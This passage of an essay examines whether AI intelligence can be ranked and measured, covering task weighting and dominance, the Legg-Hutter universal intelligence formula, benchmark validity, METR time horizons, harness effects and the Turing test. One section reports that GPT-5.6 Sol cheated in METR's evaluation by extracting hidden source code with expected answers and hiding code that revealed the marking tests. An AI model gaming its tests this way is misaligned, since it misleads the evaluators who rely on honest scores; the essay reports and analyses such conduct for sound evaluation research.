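Weighting the subjects equally produces a tie at 66.7, but that result depends on how the subjects are divided. Suppose one researcher splits visual tasks into photographs and diagrams, and A averages 40 over the two while B averages 80. Equal weights on the resulting four subjects put B ahead by 70 to 60. Researchers must decide what counts as one subject before they can weight subjects equally, which is why Chilson and Schwitzgebel object to the list of tasks as well as to the weights.

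A practical purpose can determine how to weight different abilities. A publisher choosing between A and B can weight the subjects by the hours its staff spend on each. An economist who wants to know how much paid work AI could take over can weight tasks by the wages people earn for them. Neither would need to measure intelligence in general, and neither would be doing so. The objection applies to someone who ranks minds without specifying a purpose.

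Some rankings also hold whatever the weights. Suppose a third system, C, scores 95, 85 and 75.

| System | Mathematics | Visual tasks | Writing | Mathematics counts half | Visual tasks count half | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 40 | 70 | 72.5 | 60 | 66.7 |
| B | 60 | 80 | 60 | 65 | 70 | 66.7 |
| C | 95 | 85 | 75 | 87.5 | 85 | 85 |

C beats A by 5 marks in mathematics, 45 in visual tasks and 5 in writing. With weights *w*₁, *w*₂ and *w*₃, its overall lead is

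5*w*₁ + 45*w*₂ + 5*w*₃

which can't fall below 5 if the weights total 1. C's lead over B can't fall below 5 either. C therefore dominates both. One system dominates another if it is at least as good on every task considered and better on some, so that no weighting can put it behind.

Dominance also holds under rules more complicated than a weighted sum. Chilson and Schwitzgebel allow for a rule under which a system loses many marks for incompetence at something important. If a system's overall score were its worst result, C would have 75, B 60 and A 40. C can't lose under any rule in which a better result on one task never lowers the total. The spacing of the marks, Lewis's main complaint about capability scales, doesn't matter either, because dominance depends only on which system does better on each task. For the same reason, dominance can't establish how far ahead C is, let alone that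 it is twice as intelligent as A.

Whether one system dominates another still depends on how the tasks are listed. Suppose B's 80 for visual tasks is an average of 90 on photographs and 70 on diagrams, while C's 85 is an average of 75 on photographs and 95 on diagrams. If the researchers list photographs separately, B beats C on that task and C no longer dominates B. Dominance is harder to achieve on a longer and more detailed list, because a system loses it by scoring lower on even one task.

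### A scale that includes every possible task

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to avoid picking tasks by including all of them. Their formula, from *Universal Intelligence* (2007), is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment μ in a set *E*. The agent, π, is anything that receives observations and rewards and chooses actions, whether it is a program or a person pressing buttons. An environment is a rule, possibly with some chance in it, that responds to each action with a new observation and a reward. One of Legg and Hutter's examples is a game in which the player guesses how many heads will show when two coins land, and wins the coins if the guess is right. *V*(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, and they admit only environments where the total can't exceed 1. *E* contains all such environments that a computer could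 simulate.

*E* is infinite, so its members can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter gave simpler environments more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. *K*(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, and each extra bit halves the weight. A 10-bit environment has a weight of 1/1,024, and a 20-bit environment has a weight of about one in a million.

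Some of the resulting rankings are sensible. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue does superbly in one fairly complex environment, chess, but badly almost everywhere else, so it scores below a very basic program that just keeps a table of which actions have brought rewards after each observation. But nobody can calculate the scores exactly, since no procedure finds the shortest program in every case. Legg and Joel Veness wrote in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) that the measure is not suitable for evaluating real agents directly. Legg and Hutter didn't know where humans would rank, but thought they might not score very high compared with some machine learning algorithms, because much of the brain is specialised for handling information from the human senses. Even someone who accepts the definition can't use it to check whether a language model has overtaken a person.

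A deeper problem with the weights is that *K* depends on the choice of "reference machine", the idealised computer that runs the programs, because a program's length depends on the language it is written in. Legg and Hutter considered this a small worry. A translation program of fixed length lets one machine run another's programs, so changing machines lengthens the shortest descriptions by at most a constant. Leike explains in his thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), that in prediction a different machine changes the number of errors only by a constant. In the intelligence formula, however, the length is an exponent, so ten extra bits make an environment count for about a thousandth as much.

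In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) show how much a score can depend on the choice of weights. They imagine an environment in which an agent's first action earns it either the maximum reward forever or no reward ever. They give this environment a weight of 0.999 and all the others together the remaining 0.001. An agent that happens to choose the right first action then scores above 0.999, while one that chooses wrongly scores below 0.001, however well it does in the other environments.

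Leike and Hutter prove that any agent a computer can run, even one that does nothing, scores arbitrarily close to the maximum on some reference machine. They also show that AIXI, the theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score on its own reference machine, can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on another. They conclude that the intelligence score is "entirely subjective".

These reference machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter call them unnatural. A defender of the scale could try to rule them out by finding a natural one. Markus Müller tried this in 2010 by asking which machines other machines simulate most easily, but the calculation had no stable answer. Requiring a short translation from some trusted machine doesn't help, because someone must then choose the trusted machine. Legg and Hutter's definition avoids choosing among tasks, but someone must still choose the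 reference machine, which determines how much weight each task gets.

Dominance can't justify a scale that covers every possible task because, as Leike and Hutter also prove, no agent dominates any other across all computable environments. If two agents differ, they must choose different actions after some shared history. A mathematician can then describe an environment that leads both agents to that point, rewards one choice forever and never rewards the other. Either choice can be the rewarded one, so the agent that looked better overall can be made to do worse in that environment.

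No AI system will ever be better than people at everything, so a forecaster who claims that AI will exceed human intelligence needs a shorter list of tasks. The obvious list contains those that people do and care about. Chilson and Schwitzgebel object that such lists are anthropocentric because they leave out whatever humans are bad at. This is a fair objection to a definition of intelligence in general, but it has less force against a forecast that machines will overtake humans at what humans do, because the forecast is about human tasks.

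### Einstein at a thousand times the speed

*Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022) presents both sides of an argument between Pinker and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson over whether anything could count as superintelligence. Pinker defends *g* as a measure of differences between people, but says it isn't a mechanism, just as horsepower is a meaningful figure that doesn't explain how cars move. He calls "general intelligence", as AI researchers use the term, "meaningless". He argues that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments, since a basketball strategy that is clever for winning a game is stupid for losing it on purpose. He expects engineers to produce "just better and better gadgets", not superintelligence.

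Aaronson admitted that he had no principled definition of superintelligence, so he offered an example. Suppose an AI says whatever Albert Einstein would say, but thinks a thousand times faster. Given the physics of 1904, it discovers special relativity in a few hours and general relativity a few days later. If thinking is computation, a simulation of Einstein's brain could do this in principle. Aaronson then added sped-up copies of the mathematician John von Neumann, Jane Austen and others, who could all work together. He thought that nearly anyone would call the result superintelligent, and that the only question left was the engineering one of whether it can be built.

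The fast copy in Aaronson's example dominates Einstein because it gives the same answers sooner, so ranking the two doesn't require a scale of intelligence. Aaronson's "thousand" compares two lengths of time, so it makes sense, unlike Alexandr Wang's "1000x smarter".

Pinker replied that "in many areas Einstein was no Einstein", citing Einstein's views on quantum physics and his call for a world government. Einstein himself is the only person a sped-up Einstein would surpass in every field, and the copy would probably write worse novels than Austen. Aaronson's team is harder to dismiss, because it has a sped-up expert for each field it covers. Pinker also argued that a thousandfold speed-up would make a negligible difference in a search through all possible scientific theories, since their number grows exponentially. Aaronson answered that the copy already has Einstein's talent for finding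 shortcuts in that search.

Pinker is also right that "speeding up scientists a thousandfold would not speed up science a thousandfold," because scientists have to wait for experiments. The wait limits how much the team could achieve in a year, but it doesn't put the team behind human scientists, who must wait for the same experiments.

Aaronson and Pinker resumed the argument a month later, in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!* Pinker now compared superintelligence to Superman's powers. He said that anyone can list flight, X-ray vision and great strength, and would recognise them on sight, but no single physiology produces them all and no dose of steroids will either. Aaronson pointed out that this was a different claim, because Pinker had earlier seemed to say that nobody could recognise a superintelligence and was now saying that nobody would ever meet one.

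On this second claim, Aaronson imagined a nineteenth-century sceptic hearing about a machine that plays music, keeps a calendar, sends messages and does difficult sums. The sceptic might well ask why one "superpower" should provide such different abilities, but the general-purpose computer provides them all. Pinker's analogy is a good reason not to infer that one machine will do everything merely because people can imagine it, but it is a weak argument that no machine will.

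### Is there a general intelligence to rank?

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then leaving Meta, reopened the dispute in December 2025 by calling the concept of general intelligence "complete BS" on a podcast. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports the exchange that followed. LeCun argued that human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to us. People are terrible at chess, he said, because they lack the memory to search through enough moves. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, develops the argument. According to the paper, Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best human player ever, is good at chess only by human standards, since it isn't hard to write a program that beats him.

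Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis agreed that any finite system must specialise to some extent, but he called the brain general because it could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He described both brains and large AI models as approximate Turing machines, which are idealised computers that can carry out any calculation that can be written as step-by-step instructions. He also found it amazing that humans, who evolved for hunting and gathering, had invented chess. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

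Hassabis was talking about what a brain could learn without limits, and LeCun about what brains do within them, so they could both be right, but neither view provides a ranking. With unlimited time and memory, a 1980s home computer could also compute anything computable, so it would be as general as a brain in Hassabis's sense. To say that one system is ahead of another, Hassabis would have to bring back the limits and choose some tasks.

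LeCun denies that general intelligence exists but still expects machines to overtake people. *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, quotes him as accepting that machines will "eventually surpass human intelligence in all domains where humans are intelligent". He is predicting that machines will outdo people at each of a list of human abilities. Goldfeder and colleagues propose a similar goal, AI that can "learn to exceed humans at anything important that we can do", and would judge it by how quickly it adapts to new tasks. Intelligence pluralists can therefore reject the single scale and still expect AI to surpass humans.

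### Better at two thousand things

Most real comparisons fall between that of systems A and B, whose ranking depends entirely on the weights, and that of system C, whose ranking doesn't depend on them at all. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares discuss this case on the website for their book about superintelligence, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, under the heading *Doesn't intelligence consist of multiple skills?* They imagine a brother who composes better music than his sister, while she writes better novels. Neither is clearly smarter. But if he is better at one thing and she is better at two thousand, they think it "a little silly" to insist that the two are equal.

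Some arithmetic supports them. Suppose there are 2,001 skills, and the better sibling at each one leads by 10 marks. The brother, who is better only at music, comes out ahead overall only if music gets more than half of the total weight. Hardly anyone would defend that weighting, so the sister is ahead for nearly every purpose, even though she doesn't dominate him.

The conclusion depends on the margins. If he leads by 100 marks at his one skill and she leads by 10 at each of hers, he wins once his skill gets more than one eleventh of the total weight, or about 9%. That may be too much weight for composing music but too little for noticing one's own mistakes. The number of skills is also easy to inflate, since anyone can divide novel-writing into plot, dialogue, description and so on until there are two thousand parts.

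Yudkowsky and Soares say they need only show that AI systems will surpass people at skills "of immense practical importance". Their case doesn't depend on the count, and they say they needn't assign an exact intelligence level to ChatGPT, people or fruit flies. This makes the ranking depend on a purpose, as the publisher's did, and the dispute becomes about which skills matter and what machines will be able to do.

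### Do current systems dominate people?

Current AI systems do not dominate people on any broad list of human tasks, and leading figures at the companies that build them have said so. At Davos in January 2026, Hassabis said that current systems were "nowhere near" human-level AGI (Fortune, 2026). The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity* reports that Oriol Vinyals, who helps to lead Google's Gemini models, said that they were strong at code and mathematics but still couldn't learn from experience or produce real breakthroughs. Chilson and Schwitzgebel added that AI systems struggled to interpret everyday visual scenes reliably and to match human dexterity.

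Failures like these can go out of date within months, and the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis announced in November 2026 would be a real breakthrough if it holds. But the remaining gaps that Wang attributed to a lack of know-how, rather than a lack of intelligence, still count against dominance, because falling short of people at even one task on the list is enough to rule it out, whatever the reason.

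The result is different on shorter lists. Chess programs dominate every human player if the list contains only chess. On a list that mixes mathematics, programming, household chores and learning a new job over several months, neither people nor machines dominate, and the winner depends on how the items are weighted. Anyone who says that AI has already surpassed human intelligence overall is either using a narrow list or relying on unstated weights.

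Dominance is a severe standard, though. A physics professor who can't whistle doesn't dominate a child who can. People compare one another's abilities every day without requiring dominance, usually with a job or a course of study in mind. AI systems' failure to dominate people therefore doesn't show that they are behind people, or only level with them.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that dominance is coming, arguing that people will probably keep outperforming machines at some things as long as brains and AI systems have different architectures. This is a good reason to expect uneven abilities, but system C's results were also uneven, and it still beat A and B even in its weakest subject. To show that people will keep a lead somewhere, the critics would need to name an ability that machines can't acquire, or can't acquire without losing another.

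They also cite the philosopher Susan Schneider, who calls systems with this mixture of superhuman skills and serious deficits "savant systems". She warns that anyone who expects AI to become just like us before it becomes superintelligent might be caught off guard.

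## What does a machine's test score measure?

The comparison of systems A, B and C assumed that a system with 90 marks in mathematics is good at mathematics. Psychologists use the term construct validity for how well a test measures the quality its makers say it measures. They developed the idea for qualities such as personality, which nobody can check directly, so the evidence has to be indirect. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) lists several kinds of evidence. For instance, the questions should cover every important part of the quality, and the scores should predict how people do later, outside the test. Scores should also correlate with scores on other tests of the same quality, but not with scores on tests of different qualities.

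This kind of evidence concerns a test and the people who took it, so researchers have to gather new evidence if a machine takes the same test.

### Giving human tests to machines

Alexandr Wang's argument is based on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. Candidates can't use calculators, so the setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. Bean and colleagues point out that a high score therefore wouldn't predict how well an LLM performs with larger numbers, which were difficult for LLMs. The setters had no reason to worry about this, because a pupil who can solve the exam's problems can nearly always do long multiplication too.

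A machine can also get the right answers without the skill. One way is contamination, where the questions, or close copies of them, were in the model's training data. A pupil might memorise one leaked paper, but developers train LLMs on much of the internet, including old exams and their solutions. Another way is shortcut learning, where a program learns an accidental pattern that correlates with correct answers. If the right option in a multiple-choice test is usually the longest, a program can score well by choosing the longest, but it would fail if the options were equally long.

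Passing a test is weaker evidence of a skill when more candidates without the skill can pass. Suppose that half of 100 candidates have a skill, and that 40 of those 50 pass a test of it. If only one of the other 50 passes, then 40 of the 41 who pass have the skill, or 98%. Now suppose the candidates are machines, and 20 of the 50 without the skill pass because of contamination or shortcuts. Then only 40 of the 60 that pass have the skill, or 67%, even though the test and the pass mark are the same. The size of the drop depends on how many machines without the skill pass, so a critic needs to show, rather than assume, that a particular test lets them pass.

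### Wishful mnemonics

The name of a test can hide the problem. In the 1970s, AI programmers liked to label parts of their programs "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL". The computer scientist Drew McDermott called these labels wishful mnemonics (a mnemonic is a name that reminds a programmer what a piece of code is for). In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (McDermott, 1976), he complained that a researcher who calls the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" has assumed what he needed to show, and will probably mislead himself most of all. McDermott suggested calling the loop "G0034" instead and seeing whether the researcher could still convince anybody that it understood something.

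Melanie Mitchell applied the point to benchmarks in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021). Researchers name benchmarks after the skills they hope to test, as with the General Language Understanding Evaluation and the RACE Reading Comprehension Dataset. By 2021, the best programs had beaten the human scores on both. Those scores came mostly from people paid per task online, but newspapers reported that computers were getting better than humans at reading. According to Mitchell, the benchmarks tested only very limited versions of the skills in their names, and programs could pass many of them by using shortcuts. A headline saying that a program had outscored online workers on a test with a neutral name would have been just as accurate, but few people would have concluded from it that machines could read.

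Wishful mnemonics are one of four fallacies that Mitchell blames for overconfident predictions about AI. Another is to treat success at a narrow task as a step along a continuum towards general intelligence. She quotes the engineer Stuart Dreyfus, who compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. A third is to assume that whatever is hard for people is hard for machines. Researchers at Google DeepMind called the board game Go one of "the most challenging of domains", but charades, which children can play, was far beyond any machine when Mitchell wrote. The fourth, that intelligence is all in the brain and doesn't depend on the body, has less to do with test scores.

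Mitchell wrote before ChatGPT, and LLMs have since become able to answer questions about almost any text a user gives them. Her criticism of the 2021 headlines was still right, because test scores at the time didn't show that ability. But a wishful name is only a reason to ask for evidence. McDermott said that a programmer who uses such a name is begging the question "until proven innocent", which allows that some programs might deserve their labels.

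### A review of 445 benchmarks

Bean and colleagues looked at how much evidence benchmark makers provide. They started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language technology. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, an LLM narrowed them to 522, and 29 expert reviewers chose the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

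About 78% of the papers defined what they were trying to measure. Nearly half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, such as turning a request in English into a working database query. Just over half of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity, and about a third compared models with people. Only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing results, so in the rest a reader can't tell whether a two-point lead was due to chance.

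The review's percentages are approximate because they depend on the reviewers' judgement. When two reviewers read the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review examined what benchmark makers had reported. A benchmark may work well even if its makers never defended it, but readers can't assume that it does.

### How METR builds a time horizon

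Forecasters often rely on time horizons, a measure from the research non-profit METR. An AI system's time horizon is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) because it was unclear what benchmark scores meant in the real world, and hours of human work are easier to picture.

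The current version uses 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays professionals to do a task against the clock, typically about four attempts per task, and averages the times of those who succeed. For 29% of the tasks it has no usable times and relies on an expert's figure, as Nguyen and Fithian (2026) explain in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. The AI system then attempts each task about six times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. Finally, METR fits a curve to the results:

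log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* log₂(*t*)

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, *p* is the system's chance of success, and log on the left is the natural logarithm. The left-hand side is zero when *p* is 50%, so the 50% time horizon is 2^(*α*/*β*). If *t* is in minutes, *α* is 4.2 and *β* is 0.6, the horizon is 2⁷, or 128 minutes. The same system should succeed 98.5% of the time on one-minute tasks and 35% of the time on 256-minute tasks. Its 80% horizon would be 26 minutes.

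METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the hours in a time horizon measure task difficulty. Journalists and investors often misread them as the time a system can work unsupervised, but AI systems usually finish the tasks much faster than people do. A system with a two-hour horizon also cannot necessarily do everything a person can do in two hours, because the tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, whereas most jobs involve other people and knowledge built up over months. The horizon also varies with the subject. In a January note, METR (2026) reported that horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter.

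Measuring a task's difficulty by how long it takes people risks the mistake Mitchell described, assuming that what is hard for people is hard for machines. METR's own data show that length is only part of what makes a task hard for AI. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third.

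Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, estimated how a task's difficulty for AI varies with the time it takes humans, without assuming the shape of the relationship in advance. Across the whole suite, the relationship is strong and close to the straight line that METR assumes. But difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans two minutes and those that take 30. A system therefore needs much less improvement to go from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 than from 30 minutes to five hours, although METR's chart shows both as a tenfold gain. In other areas the relationship can disappear, and METR found that human time was a poor guide to AI success at understanding videos.

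Nguyen and Fithian also gave each system an ability score that didn't have to be converted into hours. After rescaling, these scores matched the horizons from a METR-style fit almost exactly. This suggests that the chart tracks how good AI systems are at tasks like METR's. The conversion into hours of human work is less certain. Anyone who reads the hours as a measure of ability at work in general also assumes that METR's tasks resemble the other work people do.

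### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different horizons from one set of runs. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. In others, it hid code in its intermediate submissions, and that code revealed the tests METR would use to mark its work.

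| How METR treats cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts it as failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts it as success | over 270 hours | none reported |

The formula shows how a change in the marking can have such a large effect. Suppose a system with *α* = 4.2 and *β* = 0.6 is credited with extra successes on long tasks, so that its success rate falls more slowly as tasks get longer. If *β* drops to 0.4 and *α* stays the same, the horizon goes from 128 minutes to about 24 hours. METR has few long tasks to constrain the curve, and METR (2026) had already noted in March that none takes a person more than 30 hours. A horizon of 270 hours is therefore an extrapolation far beyond the longest task. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating doesn't help much, because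 METR then had no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

The rule for scoring cheating also changes what the score measures. If cheating counts as failure, the score reflects what the model does within the rules, and a model that cheats gets no credit even if it could have solved the task honestly. If cheating counts as success, the score reflects how often the model can get the marking program to accept its work, which takes a different skill from writing the software. METR didn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

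### The software around the model

To take most tests, a model needs a harness, the software that passes it information, carries out its actions and controls what it remembers. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, shows how much the harness can affect a score. The benchmark consists of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out the goal and the rules by trying things. Scores depend on how many actions the player needs compared with people.

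ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with one that uses features OpenAI designed for its own models. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The second harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the record when it gets long. The choice of harness affected the score more than the amount of reasoning did. With reasoning switched off, Astra still scored 96.7% in the second harness, well above its best result in the standard one.

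However, the figures that spread were Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the standard harness, and admits that TNW had printed the same comparison without saying so. Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness. Readers who credited the whole gap between 99.9% and 7.8% to the new model mistook a property of the model and its software together for a property of the model alone.

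The true score isn't necessarily 62.7%. ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare companies' models on equal terms, and believes a future AGI should be able to pass under those conditions. The other result is a better guide to what Astra can do for customers, because they will use it with OpenAI's features. And the human players could remember what they had been thinking a move earlier.

Faulty marking can also distort scores. In SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard test of programming ability, models try to fix 500 real bugs in published software, and automatic tests check each fix. In February 2026, OpenAI released an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. As The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, at least 59.4% of them had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. Those problems make up about one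 in six of the full 500. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. The faulty tests lowered scores and the earlier exposure raised them, and nobody can tell from a final score how far the two effects cancelled out. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

### Engineering without research judgement

Many predictions of rapid progress depend on AI systems doing AI research, and in most tests of this, a system has to improve a number that a computer can check. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tried a harder test. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that LLMs adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model that makes predictions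 from tables is given data unlike what it has seen before. They gave each question to an agent, an AI system that works through many steps on a computer by itself, and asked researchers who wrote the original papers to grade the result. Contamination was not a worry because the answers weren't online.

Each agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model access, and time on specialised chips. The agents read the literature, repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset complete papers. They did all the engineering without human help, except that the researchers fixed a bug in the harness. Of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand, nine expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors.

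Both papers were nevertheless clear rejections, with overall marks of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents began with sensible ideas, much like the original authors' own, but dropped them after small tests on data they had picked or made up. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The other tried a few signals, found that none worked and argued that no such signal could work, which Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called "a huge leap". AI reviewers kept telling the agents that their drafts weren't good enough, and the agents responded by adding caveats. Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

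A person who could do all that engineering in six days would probably also know that a handful of hand-picked examples can't settle a research question, so an employer might safely infer the second skill from the first in a job applicant. These agents had the first skill without the second, so a benchmark of research engineering would have been a misleading measure of their ability to do research.

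The study is small. The graders knew that a machine had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway superintelligence is imminent. A second run on the question about tables, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, failed in much the same way, so a quirk of one model is unlikely to explain the failure. But stronger models have come out since, and the researchers couldn't test Anthropic's best model of the time because Anthropic had limited that model's abilities in AI research.

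Ordinary peer review might have produced a more favorable verdict, but it is a noisy test even of human work. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on roughly a quarter of them, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review had been rerun. A company can also submit many machine-written papers and announce only the one that is accepted.

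### When tests understate ability

Researchers who expect rapid progress can accept most of this and still reply that bad tests can understate ability as well as overstate it. SWE-bench Verified marked correct programs as wrong. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described how the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every move and, in long games, its oldest moves too. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the earlier play, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI had an obvious interest in that result, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra later found an effect in the same direction. Critics who cite low scores, like enthusiasts who cite high ones, therefore need to show that the scores measure the ability in question.

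The reply can also draw on tests that researchers designed to resist memorising and shortcuts, such as ARC-AGI-3, whose games are meant to be new to every player. On the standard harness, GPT-5.5 scored 0.4%, GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8% and Astra 62.7%. ARC Prize had expected machines to keep needing more moves than people, even in games they solved. With OpenAI's features switched on, Astra needed fewer moves than the typical human player on 96% of levels. If shortcuts explained most of the earlier progress, scores should have stalled on a test designed to exclude them.

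This is good evidence that the models learned something more general than the answers to old tests, though it is harder to say how general. ARC Prize says that it is "not claiming that it is AGI", because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which much of life lacks. METR adds that developers can turn any task a computer can mark into a training exercise. A new test may therefore have no leaked questions and still consist of the kind of task models have had the most practice on.

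Some achievements don't depend on a benchmark. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks, and that Astra has helped to solve other old problems in mathematics. If such a proof is correct, the model can't have copied it from its training data, because nobody had a proof before. The task's name can't mislead anyone either, because the task was to prove the theorem and a correct proof does that. Mathematicians can check the proof line by line without any theory of what intelligence is.

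A correct proof shows that a system could prove that theorem, given the help and the number of attempts it had. It is weaker evidence of how well the system does work that nobody can check in this way, such as deciding which experiment is worth running or when to give up on an idea. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study got those decisions wrong, and a forecaster who expects them to improve along with the mathematics needs evidence that the two abilities are linked in machines.

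## Does performing like a thinker show that a machine has a mind?

People disagree about whether a machine is thinking even when it proves a new theorem. Some say it must be, because good answers are the only evidence of thought people ever get from one another. Critics reply that this reasoning is another way of mistaking a model for reality, because it treats a system that produces what a mind would produce as if it were a mind.

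### Turing's game and Block's table

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing called the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to deserve discussion and proposed replacing it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden players, a person and a machine, and has to say which is the person. Turing predicted that in about fifty years machines would play so well that the average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of guessing right after five minutes. He expected that by then people would talk of machines thinking without being contradicted. Some critics said that a machine might play well and feel nothing. Turing answered that nobody can observe another person's thoughts either, and that we politely assume everyone thinks.

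The philosopher Ned Block replied in 1981 with an imaginary machine that passes the test without thinking. Its programmers write out every possible conversation of a given length in which the machine's side makes sense, and store them in a table. When the interrogator types a message, the machine finds a conversation that begins with everything the two have typed so far, and prints the next line. It would never give a foolish answer, but Block said it had the intelligence of a toaster, because its programmers had done all the thinking.

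Nobody could build this machine. Suppose the interrogator types only 300 characters, and only two characters would make sense at each point. The table would still need an entry for each of 2³⁰⁰ messages, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so each atom would have to store 20 billion entries.

Block's main point, that passing the test and thinking are different things, holds even though the table would be too large to build. But because a real machine can't be such a table, one that passes must work out its answers in some more compact way, which might or might not involve thinking. Block's example shows that good conversation doesn't guarantee intelligence, but not that it is poor evidence of intelligence.

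### How GPT-4.5 passed

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) reported that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had passed the test. They ran it with 126 students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people recruited online. Each interrogator used a split screen to chat with a person and a machine for five minutes. An interrogator who can't tell them apart will pick the machine as the human half the time. Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 73% of the time and Meta's LLaMa-3.1 56% of the time.

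The researchers told both models to play a character, which Dolan (2026), in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*, describes as an introverted young person who knew internet culture and slang. When they told the models only that they were taking part in a Turing test, the share of tests in which judges took the model for a human fell to 36% for GPT-4.5 and 38% for LLaMa. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Benjamin Bergen, one of the two researchers, says that the models could appear human but were less able to work out how to do so.

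Most interrogators made small talk, asking about the other player's day, opinions and feelings. They tended to take spelling mistakes and gaps in knowledge as signs of a human. A machine could therefore do better by showing less knowledge. Bergen doubts that these are the abilities Turing had in mind, and thinks the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness".

The scores of the weaker systems support him. Interrogators picked ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple rules, as the human 23% of the time. They picked OpenAI's GPT-4o, which played without a character, 21% of the time. Nobody thinks ELIZA is as intelligent as GPT-4o. Giving GPT-4.5 a character to play also about doubled its score without making it twice as intelligent.

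When the researchers repeated the test with 205 new participants and longer, 15-minute conversations, interrogators still picked GPT-5 as the human 59% of the time, compared with 17% for ELIZA. The journal version of the study, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), concludes that the systems can imitate people well in short conversations, and that this raises doubts about the test as a measure of intelligence.

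### The comment in Nature

In February 2026, *Nature* published *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in which two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist argued that it does (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026). They started from a common definition, on which a system is generally intelligent if it can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. This requires breadth, meaning abilities in several fields such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance in each.

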